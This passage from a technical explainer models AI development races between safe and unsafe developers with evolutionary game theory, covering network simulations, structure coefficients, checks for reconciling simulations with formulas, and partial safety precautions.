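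Weak selection is a restrictive assumption here. The formula requires βZ times the payoff differences to be small. With early-regime payoffs and 100 developers, β could be at most about 0.0001, a thousandth of the value in the running example. In the late regime, the limit is about 50 times higher. Antal and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions can be very different when selection is strong and mutations are rare. A modeller then has to calculate the fixation probabilities and solve the whole Markov chain.

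### Counting the safe strategies

Because AS and CS earn the same payoff against each other, a single newcomer of either kind can take over a population of the other only by drift, with probability 1/Z. Without selection, AU has a share of one third when all three strategies are present and one half when only AS and AU are. An AU share of 40% in a simulation of all three strategies therefore shows selection in favour of unsafe play, even though most developers are safe.

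In the early regime, CS does about as well against AU as AS does. If r is the ratio of a safe newcomer's fixation probability to an unsafe newcomer's, the population spends r times as long at all-AS as at all-AU, and the same time at all-CS as at all-AS. Including CS therefore raises the odds of safety from r to 2r. Listing a safe strategy twice has the same effect as making developers try safe play twice as often as unsafe play when they experiment. Antal and colleagues use this equivalence to represent biased mutation by entering a strategy several times.

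A factor of two hardly matters when r is 10¹⁴ or 10⁻⁸⁴. At β = 0.1, it lowers the risk at which safe and unsafe play are equally common by less than 0.001, but at β = 0.001 it lowers that risk from 0.77 to 0.71.

Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. In the commitment model of Han and colleagues, two of the five strategies always play UNSAFE. The version with punishment but no commitments has three strategies, AS, AU and the punishing strategy PS, and only AU always plays UNSAFE. Without selection, strategies that always play UNSAFE would therefore have a higher share in the commitment model. This difference has little effect at β = 1, but at low β it would make commitments look worse than they are.

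Drift between AS and CS has larger consequences in the late regime. In a very long race without detection at p_r = 0.5, AU is risk-dominant over AS, and CS is risk-dominant over AU because it retaliates after one round and then gets half of the market. The population can therefore cycle from AU to CS to AS and back to AU. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, a lone CS developer takes over an AU population with probability 8.3%. A lone AS developer then takes over the CS population by drift with probability 1%. Because AS developers do not retaliate, a lone AU developer can take over in turn, with probability 2.7%. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

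Unlike the pairwise results, the long-run shares in the table show how much time the population spends at each stage when mutations are rare. The last two columns give the share of AU in two variants of the model.

| β | AS | AU | CS | AU, if CS is absent | AU, if CS bears its disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 30% | 39% | 57% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 7% | 73% | 95% | 56% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% | almost 100% | 65% |

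At a selection intensity of β = 0.1, AS is about three times as common as AU, although AU is risk-dominant over AS. CS populations keep turning into AS populations by drift, while CS soon replaces AU. When β is below about 0.01, AU is slightly more common than AS. The intensity of selection therefore changes the ranking of AS and AU, which cannot happen when they are the only strategies.

The last column corrects the payoff matrix, which, as described earlier, omits the risk of disaster that CS runs while it retaliates. With the correction, CS and AU earn the same against each other at this level of risk, and stronger selection makes unsafe play more common instead of less. Han and colleagues conclude that conditionally safe developers confine unsafe play to lower levels of risk. In this example, adding CS reduces the share of AU from 95% to 7% at β = 0.1, but a little more than half of that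 reduction comes from omitting the disaster risk.

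## Do simulations confirm the formulas, and what do networks change?

The results so far come from formulas and exact calculations for mixed populations, in which every developer can race against and copy every other. Simulation can check these results and can also model industries in which each developer has only a few rivals, where most of the formulas no longer apply.

### When is simulation necessary?

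The state of a mixed population is the number of developers using each strategy, because it does not matter which developers they are. With Z developers and n strategies, there are C(Z + n − 1, n − 1) possible states. For 100 developers, the number of states grows with n as follows.

| Strategies | States |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 5,151 |
| 4 | 176,851 |
| 5 | 4,598,126 |
| 6 | 96,560,646 |

An exact solution is still practical with four strategies. A full table of transition probabilities between states would have about 31 billion entries, but nearly all of them are zero because only one developer changes strategy at a time. Each state leads to at most 12 others, so a program needs to store only about 2.3 million non-zero entries. It can then calculate the stationary distribution for any mutation rate, without random sampling or assuming the small-mutation limit.

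Fernández Domingos, Santos and Lenaerts (2023) describe *EGTtools*, an open-source Python library for such calculations. It also solves the replicator equation, applies the small-mutation limit and runs simulations, so a modeller can compare these methods on the same game. In their test, 100 players played a game in which two strategies coexist, and 0.1% of updates were random. Thirty simulations of 100 million generations each reproduced the strategies' exact average shares with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. The error was larger under weak selection, because noisier runs take longer to settle. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma with six strategies, they simulated the population instead of solving the full chain, and the shares were similar to those in the small-mutation limit.

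On a network, where developers interact only with their neighbours, it matters which developers are safe as well as how many. A network of 100 developers with two strategies has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, too many for any computer to list. The 2023 version of the EGTtools library does not support networks. Its maintainers planned to add them in version 0.1.13, and the July 2025 release, *EGTtools* (2025), is version 0.1.14.

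Simulation is also the only option when no equation describes how the players choose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports races among two to five language models and compares their moves with an evolutionary benchmark. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play users, developers and regulators. Neither study tests how the network of rivals affects safety.

### How a simulation of the race works

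Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, simulated the race between AS and AU on several networks. A link between two developers means that they race against each other and can copy each other. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Place Z developers on a network.
2. Give each one AS or AU at random, so that about half start out safe.
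3. Calculate each developer's payoff against each of its neighbours, and add these payoffs up.
4. Pick a developer at random, and then one of its neighbours at random.
5. Let the developer copy the neighbour with the probability given by the Fermi function.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. Z repetitions make one generation.
7. After a fixed number of generations, average the share of AU developers over the last 1,000 steps.
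8. Start again with new random strategies, and average the results of all the runs.

All simulations used a selection intensity of β = 1 and the costs and benefits of the running example. The risk of disaster varied in steps of 0.05. The networks differed in size, and their simulations ran for different lengths of time.

| Network | Developers | Links per developer | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
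| Mixed population | 100 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Scale-free, Barabási–Albert (BA) | 1,000 | 4 on average | 10,000 |
| Scale-free, Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin (DMS) | 1,000 | 4 on average | 10,000 |

The lattice is a 32 × 32 grid whose opposite edges join, so every developer has four neighbours. In a scale-free network, most developers have few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free type and ran 25 simulations on each network, for a total of 250 runs for every combination of parameters.

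In mixed populations, the simulations reproduced the zones that the formulas predict, but this is a limited test of the long-run formulas. The procedure has no mutation, and summing payoffs over 99 opponents makes copying nearly deterministic at β = 1, so a run's result depends almost entirely on which side of the tipping point it starts on. As explained earlier, runs that start from an even split usually agree with the risk-dominance condition.

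If only a fifth of developers had started out safe, the boundary in the running example would have been at about 0.88 instead of 0.77. In a mixed population without mutation, an average AU share of 40% would mean that everyone ended up unsafe in 40% of the runs, not that 40% of developers were unsafe in a typical run.

### Lattices and scale-free networks

Results on the square lattice were almost the same as in mixed populations, except that some safe play appeared just below the risk-dominance boundary of the early race, where mixed populations had none. Lattices with eight neighbours per developer gave similar results. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that restricting developers to a few neighbours does little for safety if every developer has the same number of neighbours.

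Scale-free networks made a much larger difference. In the early regime, unsafe play became less common for almost every combination of risk and speed, and safe play appeared at much lower levels of risk. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. Near its lower end, where the risk of disaster is fairly small, these networks did not improve safety.

The two types of scale-free network have similar numbers of hubs but differ in clustering, which is how often two neighbours of a developer are also neighbours of each other. In the BA model, developers join the network one at a time, and each links to two existing developers, usually well-connected ones. In the DMS model, each new developer links to both ends of a randomly chosen link, which creates a triangle. Unsafe play fell further on the more clustered DMS networks. The difference was clear in typical runs at p_r = 0.5 and 0.65 in the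 supplement to the 2020 preprint.

In the late regime, one figure caption in the 2022 paper also describes a fall in unsafe play, but the text reports that scale-free networks encouraged risk-taking where developers would earn more from it. Unsafe play also sometimes survived at risk levels where developers would earn more if all were safe.

### Why hubs matter

Hubs have a large influence because the simulation adds up payoffs over all of a developer's races. Suppose p_r = 0.6 in the early race and a hub has 60 neighbours. If the hub and its neighbours are all safe, the hub earns 60 × 51 = 3,060 a round. A developer with two links can earn at most about 121. Any neighbour with few links that compares itself with the hub will therefore copy it, whichever strategy the hub uses.

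An unsafe hub does even better at first, earning about 3,630 when all its neighbours are safe. But its neighbours then copy it, and once they are all unsafe, its payoff falls to about 1,840. If it is linked to a safe hub of the same size with safe neighbours, it will probably copy that hub. The outcome of competition between hubs thus tends to depend on whether SS, the payoff to a safe developer racing another safe one, is higher than UU, the payoff to an unsafe developer racing another unsafe one. SS is higher whenever the risk is above 0.33. In a mixed population, unsafe developers benefit much more from their high payoff against safe rivals.

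The comparison becomes less favourable to safety at lower risks, because an unsafe hub needs fewer safe neighbours to match a safe hub. At p_r = 0.6, an unsafe hub matches a safe hub whose neighbours are all safe if about 68% of its own neighbours are safe. The share needed falls to 34% at p_r = 0.5 and 11% at p_r = 0.4. This may explain why scale-free networks did not help near the lower end of the dilemma zone.

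The same mechanism can preserve unsafe play in the late race. With detection at 60% and p_r = 0.3, safe play earns more than unsafe play against either type of rival. But an unsafe hub with 60 links earns far more in total than its neighbours with few links, so they copy it even though its strategy is worse. Masuda argues in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that well-connected players succeed because of their connections rather than how well they play.

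### Summed or averaged payoffs?

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried dividing each developer's total payoff by its number of neighbours. The results on scale-free networks then differed only slightly from those on lattices and in mixed populations. The large improvement in safety therefore depends on summing payoffs.

Research on cooperation had already found that this choice matters. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* also used networks of 1,000 players with an average of four links each, and summed each player's payoffs. It found that cooperators could take over scale-free networks in conditions where they failed on regular ones. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* notes that averaging payoffs can remove this advantage.

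Masuda obtained a similar result by charging players for every game they played. The simulations had 5,000 players with eight links on average. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned nothing. A charge of about 0.24 per game was enough to weaken the benefit of scale-free networks, and a charge of 1 removed it. In a mixed population or on a lattice, the same charge has no effect, because everyone plays the same number of games and so loses the same amount.

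The race model includes no cost of taking part in a race. If each race cost 55 a round, a hub whose neighbours were all safe would lose 240 a round, while a safe developer with two safe neighbours would lose only 8. Small developers would then look more successful, and hubs would copy them.

Whether summing or averaging payoffs is more realistic depends on what a link represents. *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* explains that averaging allows for people's limited time and energy, but argues that it removes too much of the advantage of having many connections. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that some technology companies compete in many markets and others in only a few. A company that leads in 60 markets earns more than one that leads in two. But summing payoffs in this model also gives every link its own prize of 10,000, so a hub can win 60 of them.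 If all the developers are racing towards a single technology, there is only one prize, and averaging is probably more realistic.

### Making the best-connected developers safe

If other developers copy hubs, a regulator might improve the whole industry by making only a few developers safe. To test this, Cimpeanu and colleagues added "zealots", developers who play AS whatever they earn. They converted developers in order of their number of links, starting with the best-connected. They classed a developer as a hub if it had at least a third as many links as the best-connected one, which should give about ten hubs in a network of 1,000.

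In the early race at p_r = 0.5, safety rose sharply as the hubs became zealots. Converting the best-connected of the remaining developers added a smaller improvement, and then the effect levelled off. Cimpeanu and colleagues also converted the top 10% of developers in reverse order, with the biggest hubs last. Safety rose less steeply, which suggests that the sharp rise came from converting the hubs and not just from the number of zealots. In mixed populations, where all developers have the same number of links, making 10% of them zealots had very little effect on the rest.

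At p_r = 0.1, developers in the early race would earn more from unsafe play. Zealots reduced unsafe play in this case too, but more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulating a few well-connected developers could be a reasonable policy when the risk is unknown.

In the late race, a single zealot (0.1% of the population) at the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe. This is partly because, with detection at 60%, AS earns more than AU against either opponent at both risk levels tested (0.1 and 0.3), so AU persists mainly through the influence of unsafe hubs. At p_r = 0.1, however, developers would earn more if all were unsafe, and one zealot could prevent that outcome.

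Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested whether financial support would make zealots more influential. They turned 10% of the hubs into zealots, probably only one developer per network. They then either gave the zealots a payoff bonus, as if they developed at twice the normal speed, or raised their payoffs by 10 million so that others would always copy them. Both changes improved safety only slightly; a developer can directly influence only its neighbours, however high its payoff.

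All of these experiments used summed payoffs. With averaged payoffs, a hub would not look more successful than its neighbours merely because it has more links, so converting it should have less effect. The model also uses a single network for both competition and imitation. A regulator would need to know which companies others imitate, and these may not be the ones that compete in the most markets.

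### A formula for structured populations

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, extended the risk-dominance condition to networks and other population structures. When selection is weak, AS is more common than AU on average if

σ·SS + SU > US + σ·UU.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population structure, the copying rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. *The σ law of evolutionary dynamics in community-structured populations* (2012) interprets it as a measure of how much more often players meet others with their own strategy than those with the other strategy. When σ = 1, the formula is the usual risk-dominance condition. When σ is very large, the formula becomes SS > UU, so selection favours safety whenever developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe.

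A single number is enough because, under weak selection, the effect on the average share of AS is a weighted sum of the four payoffs, and swapping the names of the two strategies must reverse this effect. SS and UU must therefore have equal and opposite weights, and so must SU and US. The ratio of these two weights is σ. The proof by Tarnita and colleagues applies at any mutation rate, but only to copying rules in which all players are equally likely to be replaced or all are equally likely to be copied. They expected the condition to hold for most other symmetric rules too.

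In the early race, if only the prize counts, the condition becomes

p_r > 1 − σ/[(σ + 2)s].

This equals 1 − 1/(3s) at σ = 1 and approaches 1 − 1/s, the lower end of the dilemma zone, as σ grows.

Many published values of σ are for the death–birth rule, in which a randomly chosen player gives up its place and its neighbours compete to fill it according to their success. If each of Z players has k neighbours, *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (2018) gives

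σ = [(k + 1)Z − 4k] / [(k − 1)Z].

The race simulations use pairwise comparison instead. With this rule and rare mutations, σ is (Z − 2)/Z on a lattice, the same as in a mixed population. A developer can change strategy only by comparing itself with a neighbour that uses the other strategy. Without selection, just under half of each of these two developers' links are, on average, to developers with the same strategy as its own, however many links it has. The next table applies this result to the running example with its full payoffs.

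| Structure and copying rule | σ | AS is favoured when p_r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed population of 100 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 lattice, four neighbours, pairwise comparison | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 lattice, eight neighbours, death–birth | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| 32 × 32 lattice, four neighbours, death–birth | 1.66 | 0.69 |

A lattice therefore makes almost no difference to the threshold under pairwise comparison, but lowers it by 0.08 under the death–birth rule. The pairwise comparison result agrees with the very small effect of lattices in the simulations. This agreement is only suggestive, because selection in the early race at β = 1 is thousands of times too strong for the formula to apply.

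For scale-free networks, weak-selection theory and the simulations give quite different results. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) compares σ for 1.3 million random networks with a rough estimate, (k + 1)/(k − 1), where k is the average number of links that a neighbour has. On the scale-free networks used for the race, k is probably about 10, which gives a σ of about 1.2 under the death–birth rule. A lattice with four neighbours has a higher σ, so scale-free networks should help safety less than the lattice does, but in the simulations they helped far more.

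The simulations differ from this theory in their copying rule, how they count payoffs, and the strength of selection. The strength of selection alone can matter a great deal. The review *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics* (2009) concludes that results for weak and strong selection on networks are not comparable, and that weak selection largely suppresses the influence of population structure.

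Tarnita and colleagues proved that σ exists but gave no general method for calculating it. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (McAvoy and Wakeley, 2020) gives one that works for any network and for either summed or averaged payoffs. The method requires the probability that each pair of players has the same strategy when there is no selection. For 1,000 developers, that means solving for about 500,000 unknowns, which is practical, whereas the full process has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

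McAvoy and Wakeley also show when a single coefficient is not enough. In one of their examples, a player produces a fixed benefit and divides it among its neighbours, so what each neighbour receives depends on how many others share it. A race would have the same property if a hub had to divide one research budget among all its markets. Payoffs would then depend on each developer's position as well as its strategy, and the condition would need separate coefficients for each pair of positions.

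## How is the fault found when simulation and analysis disagree?

A gap between a simulated race and a formula has four possible causes. The simulation may have too few runs, so the gap is only chance (sampling error). The formula may assume a limit, such as an infinite population, that the simulation is far from. The two may describe different processes, for example if the simulated developers copy one another by a slightly different rule. Finally, the formula or the code may contain a mistake. Each cause has its own test, and it helps to rule out chance before looking for a bug.

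### Sampling error

If the population has two stable states, a simulation that runs for a million steps may give only one independent observation, because each run settles in one of the states and stays there. If 30 runs split evenly between all-safe and all-unsafe, the estimated chance of safety is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,500 runs. Even if all 30 runs end up safe, the true chance of an unsafe outcome could still be nearly 10%.

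Runs on the same network are not fully independent either, because they share its hubs. *AI Development Race Can Be Mediated on Heterogeneous Networks* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the network study described above, averaged 25 runs on each of ten scale-free networks. If each run's result were all-or-nothing and the results were evenly split, 250 independent runs would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the network alone decided the outcome, there would be only ten independent observations and the standard error would be about 16 points. Averaging over the last 1,000 steps of each run adds little information, since each developer in a network of 1,000 reconsiders its strategy only about once in that time.

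Repeating the simulation with new random numbers and four times as many runs helps show whether the gap is due to chance. This halves the standard error, so a chance gap should shrink, while any other gap will stay about the same size. Sometimes a calculation is enough. At p_r = 0.775, for example, only about 18 of 30 runs (60%) that start from an even split should end up safe, while the long-run share is 99%. That gap is too large to be chance, and comes from the difference between single runs and the long-run average described above.

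Sampling error can also enter through the payoffs. Some programs simulate a number of races between each pair of strategies and use the average payoffs in the evolutionary part. In the running example, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns either about 151 a round or nothing, so the average of many races is still noisy. With 10,000 races per pairing at p_r = 0.775, the standard error is about 0.63 for US and 0.32 for UU, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 for the sum SS + SU − US − UU.

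An error of 0.7 in this sum is small beside payoffs of 50 or 150, but it changes the odds of safe play by a factor of more than 30. The logarithm of the odds is βZ/2 times the sum, and with β = 0.1 and Z = 100 the multiplier is 5, so the error changes the logarithm by 3.5. The true safe share is 99%, but the calculated share falls to about 70% if the sum is off by one standard error in the wrong direction, and to about 7% if it is off by two. The same error of 0.7 moves the threshold by only 0.003, because the sum changes by about 228 for each unit of p_r. Near a boundary, it is therefore better to compare the boundary's position in the simulation and in the formula than to compare the shares at a single level of risk.

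Putting the simulated payoffs into the exact formula isolates this kind of error. If its result then matches the simulation, the evolutionary part of the program is working and the payoffs need to be estimated from more races.

### Limits that do not apply

If the gap comes from a limit assumed in the analysis, it should shrink as the simulation moves towards that limit, often at a known rate. The risk-dominance threshold in the running example is 0.768 for an infinite population. The exact threshold is 0.771 for 100 developers and just under 0.770 for 200, so doubling the population halves the difference. A gap that stays the same when the population doubles has some other cause. The same test works for the mutation rate, since the analytical limit can require mutations to be extremely rare. It also works for the length of the runs, since a population can stay in the less favoured state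 for longer than any simulation lasts.

Special cases cause the same trouble when a formula loses its conditions on the way from one paper to another. Han and colleagues show that the late-regime condition for AS is hardest to satisfy when there is no detection, where it simplifies to

p_r > [4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] / [b(1 + 3s)].

The expression equals 0.64 with the values of the running example. The network preprint gives it as the boundary for late races with or without detection. As shown earlier, detection at 50% brings the actual boundary below zero. A correct simulation with detection would therefore find safe play far below the stated boundary, and a modeller could spend days looking for a nonexistent bug in the simulation.

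### Different processes under the same name

Descriptions of a simulation usually leave some details open, and programmers fill them in differently. The table shows the effects of several such choices in a population of five developers with p_r = 0.8, β = 0.1 and no mutation. All other settings match the running example. The first row is the process that the exact formula describes.

| Version of the process | A lone AS developer takes over | A lone AU developer takes over |
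|---|---|---|
| One developer at a time, average payoffs against all the others | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Each developer also races against itself | 16.6% | 3.9% |
| Payoffs from one randomly drawn opponent | 3.3% | 15.3% |
| Actual outcome of one race, including disasters | 22.4% | 6.7% |
| All developers reconsider at once | 0.4% | 8.9% |

Self-play is the easiest of these to introduce by accident. If a program averages each developer's payoff over the whole population, including that developer, safe play looks better than it is, because each safe developer gains a safe opponent and each unsafe developer an unsafe one. This is enough to reverse which strategy is favoured when there are five developers, but with 100 it moves the threshold by only 0.003 and could easily go unnoticed.

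Drawing one opponent at random leaves the average payoffs unchanged. But because the Fermi function is curved, the average chance of copying differs from the chance of copying at the average payoff. With 100 developers at p_r = 0.8, safe play is still favoured, but by a factor of about 10⁷ instead of 10¹⁴.

If developers compare the actual outcome of one race each, the difference is much larger. An unsafe developer then earns nothing in 80% of its races and a great deal in the rest. The probability that a rival copies it cannot exceed 1, however large the payoff, so the occasional win affects copying less than it affects the average payoff. With 100 developers, the boundary between safe and unsafe play falls from p_r = 0.77 to about 0.65. At p_r = 0.7, the formula would predict an industry that is almost always unsafe and the simulation one that is almost always safe, even though neither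 contains a mistake. The gap closes when β is very small, because the Fermi function is then nearly linear over the whole range of payoffs.

Developers can update their strategies one at a time or synchronously. The derivation of the risk-dominance condition depends on at most one developer changing strategy in each step. With synchronous updating, several may switch at once, so the number of safe developers can skip intermediate values. Under weak selection, the average change per generation is the same under both methods, but the variance of the random part is only three quarters as large with synchronous updating. The logarithm of the odds is therefore about a third larger, so odds of 10 to 1 become about 22 to 1. Cimpeanu and colleagues updated one developer at a time and report similar results with synchronous updating. This suggests that the same strategy prevails in their networks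 under either method, but the table shows that the fixation probabilities themselves can differ a lot.

The unit of time needs checking too. The network preprint uses "generation" for a single step, in which at most one developer imitates another, and its simulations on scale-free networks ran for 10 million of these steps. Many modellers use "generation" for as many steps as there are developers. With 1,000 developers, a reader who assumed that meaning would run the simulation for 1,000 times as many steps.

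For races among more than two developers, the program also has to draw groups. Han and colleagues draw them without replacement, so no developer appears twice in the same race. Drawing with replacement is easier to program and makes little difference in a large population. But it lowers the threshold from 0.969 to 0.949 in races of five among ten developers, when s = 1.5 and only the prize counts, partly because a developer can draw itself as a rival.

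Simulating each race round by round introduces further differences. At s = 1.5, an unsafe developer needs 66.7 rounds to finish, which the program must round up to 67. This reduces the developer's prize per round from 150 to about 149. The threshold falls by only 0.001, but near the boundary the odds of safe play rise three- to fourfold. At s = 1.01, rounding removes the unsafe developer's advantage completely. It needs 99.01 rounds, so it finishes in the hundredth and ties with its safe rival, whereas under the formula it wins the whole prize.

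A round-by-round simulation would also include the risk of disaster for CS, which the published payoff matrix leaves out. It could therefore show far more unsafe play in long races than the analysis does, even though it follows the stated rules more closely. The quickest way to find such differences is to compare the payoffs for each pair of strategies before simulating a population.

### Mistakes in formulas and code

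A small error in a formula can have a large effect in one regime and almost none in another. Two unsafe developers each earn (1 − p_fo²)b/2 per round of the market, and Cimpeanu and colleagues print this payoff correctly. Software that converts a PDF to plain text can drop the exponent, which leaves (1 − p_fo)b/2. With b = 4 and detection at 50%, a modeller who copied the damaged formula would get a payoff of 1 per round instead of 1.5.

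In the late regime, the error would lower the risk above which developers earn more if all are safe from 0.33 to 0, and the reversed dilemma would vanish at this level of detection. In the early regime, the risk-dominance threshold would change by only about 0.0005, so a program with this error could reproduce every published figure for early races. The two formulas are identical without detection, so tests at p_fo = 0 would also miss the error.

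Regulators in this race detect each developer independently, so deriving the payoff again from the rules confirms the version with the exponent. The version without the exponent is correct when detection is all-or-none, as Han and colleagues assume for larger races. A modeller should therefore check which assumption a paper makes before correcting its formula.

The network preprint also prints its late-regime conditions for safety with "<" where Han and colleagues have ">". The extreme case p_r = 1 shows that ">" is correct. Unsafe developers lose everything in that case, so safe play must be favoured at high risk.

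Neither slip shows that the simulations were wrong. A simulation needs the payoffs but not the inequality, which only locates a boundary for comparison. The preprint's analysis also seems to have used the correct payoff and direction. It classes a late race with 60% detection and p_r = 0.1 as one where developers would earn more from unsafe play. With the exponent, two unsafe developers earn 1.15 each, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Without the exponent, the unsafe developers would earn 0.72 each, which would reverse the classification.

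Anyone who finds an apparent error should check the typeset journal version first, then any correction and the code if it is public. The error is worth reporting only if it remains after these checks, and the report should specify which version contains it.

### Axelrod's norms model

A well-known replication shows how several of these causes can combine. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation of how social norms survive. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) reprogrammed it from his description and reached the opposite conclusion about its main result.

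The model has 20 agents, each with two traits, boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness exceeds the chance of being seen, which varies at random. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a defector it has seen. Defecting raises the defector's payoff by 3 and lowers every other agent's by 1. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the defector's by 9. After four rounds, agents whose payoffs are at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below have none, and the rest have one. Each trait consists of three bits, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent reproduces.

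Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He still concluded that the norm against defection should usually collapse, because punishing lowers an agent's score and agents who leave it to others do better. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed his conclusion with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who saw a defection and failed to punish it. The norm became established in all five runs, again of 100 generations, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo again made 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm was established in almost all of them, as Axelrod had found, but it collapsed in more and more of them as they continued, and in the long term it was usually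 absent.

The disagreement arose mainly because Axelrod's five runs were too short. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because the new program reproduced the old result at 100 generations. Bad luck was not the cause either, although five unanimous runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The system has about 10³⁶ possible states, too many for an exact solution. But mutation can take it from any state to any other, so its long-run behaviour cannot depend on where it starts. Initial conditions mattered in Axelrod's runs only because the runs were short. *Axelrod's metanorms models* adds that without mutation the system would have several states it could never leave, and the starting point would then matter permanently. The same applies to the network simulations of the AI race, which have no mutation.

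To understand the collapse, Galan and Izquierdo analysed a simplified version of the model with continuous traits. It has two stable states, one in which agents are fully vengeful and hardly ever defect, and another in which they always defect and never punish. In the first, defections are so rare that vengefulness has almost no effect on payoffs, so it can drift downwards by chance. When someone does defect, there may then be too little punishment to protect the norm. Drift from CS to AS weakens safe populations in the AI race in the same way.

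The simplified analysis also predicted that raising the reward for defection from 3 to 10 would make the norm more stable, because more frequent defections give agents a reason to remain vengeful. Few people would have thought to simulate this change. In the full simulation, the norm was established in almost all runs, as predicted.

Other changes had the opposite effect. Reducing the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% made the norm collapse much sooner, since vengefulness had longer to drift between mutations. Dividing the costs of metapunishment by ten, which Galan and Izquierdo consider more realistic, also made the norm collapse quickly. In the original version, an agent could gain at most 3 from defecting in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

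Results varied substantially across three other selection rules that fit Axelrod's general idea that successful strategies spread. When pairs of agents competed at random and the one with the higher payoff reproduced, the long-run probability of collapse was close to one. Axelrod also did not specify exactly how the population stays at 20, and different ways of doing this can significantly change the long-term results when all agents have the same payoff. Such ties are common in this model because payoffs are equal when nobody defects.

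Galan and Izquierdo stress that their work is not a criticism of Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986. A modeller today can simulate the AI race many thousands of times on an ordinary computer.

### A checklist

The checks below go from the simplest part of the program to the most complicated, so when one fails, the fault is usually in something the earlier checks did not test.

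1. Set β to 0 and turn mutation off. A lone newcomer should take over with probability 1/Z, whatever its strategy. With five developers, 10,000 runs should give about 2,000 takeovers, and the standard error is 40. This tests how the program picks developers and records takeovers. It does not test payoffs, and every version in the table above would pass it.

2. Compare the program's payoff for each pair of strategies with the formula, in both the early and the late regime and with detection at a value other than 0. Then restore β and compare the results with an exact solution for a small population. For five developers at p_r = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the two fixation probabilities should be 2.6% and 14.8%. If mutation is part of the model, solve the whole Markov chain, which has only 66 states for ten developers and three strategies, and compare the share of time spent in each state.

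3. Start the full-sized simulation from several states: all safe, all unsafe, an even split, and a point on each side of the tipping point. If the averages depend on the start, the runs have not reached the long-run distribution. They should then be compared with the probability of takeover from each starting point.

4. Change Z while keeping everything else fixed. The difference between the simulated boundary and the infinite-population one should halve when Z doubles. If the simulation matched the exact solution for five developers but differs from the exact formula for 100, the fault is probably in code that depends on the population size.

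5. Change β. With only AS and AU, the level of risk at which both newcomers are equally likely to take over should stay the same. If it moves, the program is probably not applying the Fermi rule to average payoffs.

6. Lower μ by a factor of ten, and lengthen the runs by at least as much, because mutants now arrive a tenth as often. If the simulated shares move towards the small-mutation results, the earlier mutation rate was too high for that limit. If they do not move, and more runs leave the gap unchanged, the next place to look is the calculation of the small-mutation shares themselves.

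## What changes when safety is a matter of degree?

A simulation can pass all of these checks and still mislead if it leaves out a strategy that real developers would use. The models so far allow a developer to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if its rival was. A company that skips one safety test in ten fits none of these strategies. Once the race includes partial precautions, developers can slide into fully unsafe development at levels of risk where the two-strategy formula predicts safety.

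### Undercutting

Suppose each developer takes a fixed fraction u of its steps without precautions, so that u = 0 is AS and u = 1 is AU. Its speed is then 1 + (s − 1)u, and its risk of disaster is p_r·u. If only the prize counts, as in the early regime, the value of winning is

v(u) = (1 + (s − 1)u)(1 − p_r·u),

measured in units of B/W, the prize per round. The faster developer gets v(u) and the slower one gets nothing. Two developers with the same u get v(u)/2 each.

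Now take two strategies with different values of u. The less safe one gets half its v against its own kind and all of it against the safer kind. The safer one gets half its v against its own kind and nothing otherwise. By the large-population condition, the less safe strategy is risk-dominant when

3·v(less safe) > v(safer).

Comparing u = 1 with u = 0 gives the familiar threshold of 1 − 1/(3s). But if the two strategies differ only slightly, their values of v are almost equal, and the left-hand side is nearly three times the right. A small enough cut in safety is therefore always risk-dominant, however high p_r is, unless winning is already worthless. The cut barely changes v, but the side that makes it wins the whole prize instead of half.

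With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.9, the risk is well above the two-strategy threshold of 0.78, and AS is risk-dominant over AU. But a developer who is unsafe in 10% of steps has a v of 0.96, compared with 1 for a fully safe one. With the running example's prize, this developer earns 96 a round among fully safe developers, who earn about 50 each. Among 100 developers with β = 0.1, a single such newcomer has a 99% chance of taking over. AS is risk-dominant only over developers who are unsafe in more than about 85% of steps. In the four-strategy model fitted to experimental data, a single unsafe step is also enough to defeat AS.

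The prediction therefore depends on how many levels of safety the modeller allows. The next table shows the result for 100 developers at p_r = 0.9, with β = 0.1, rare mutations and the prize as the only payoff.

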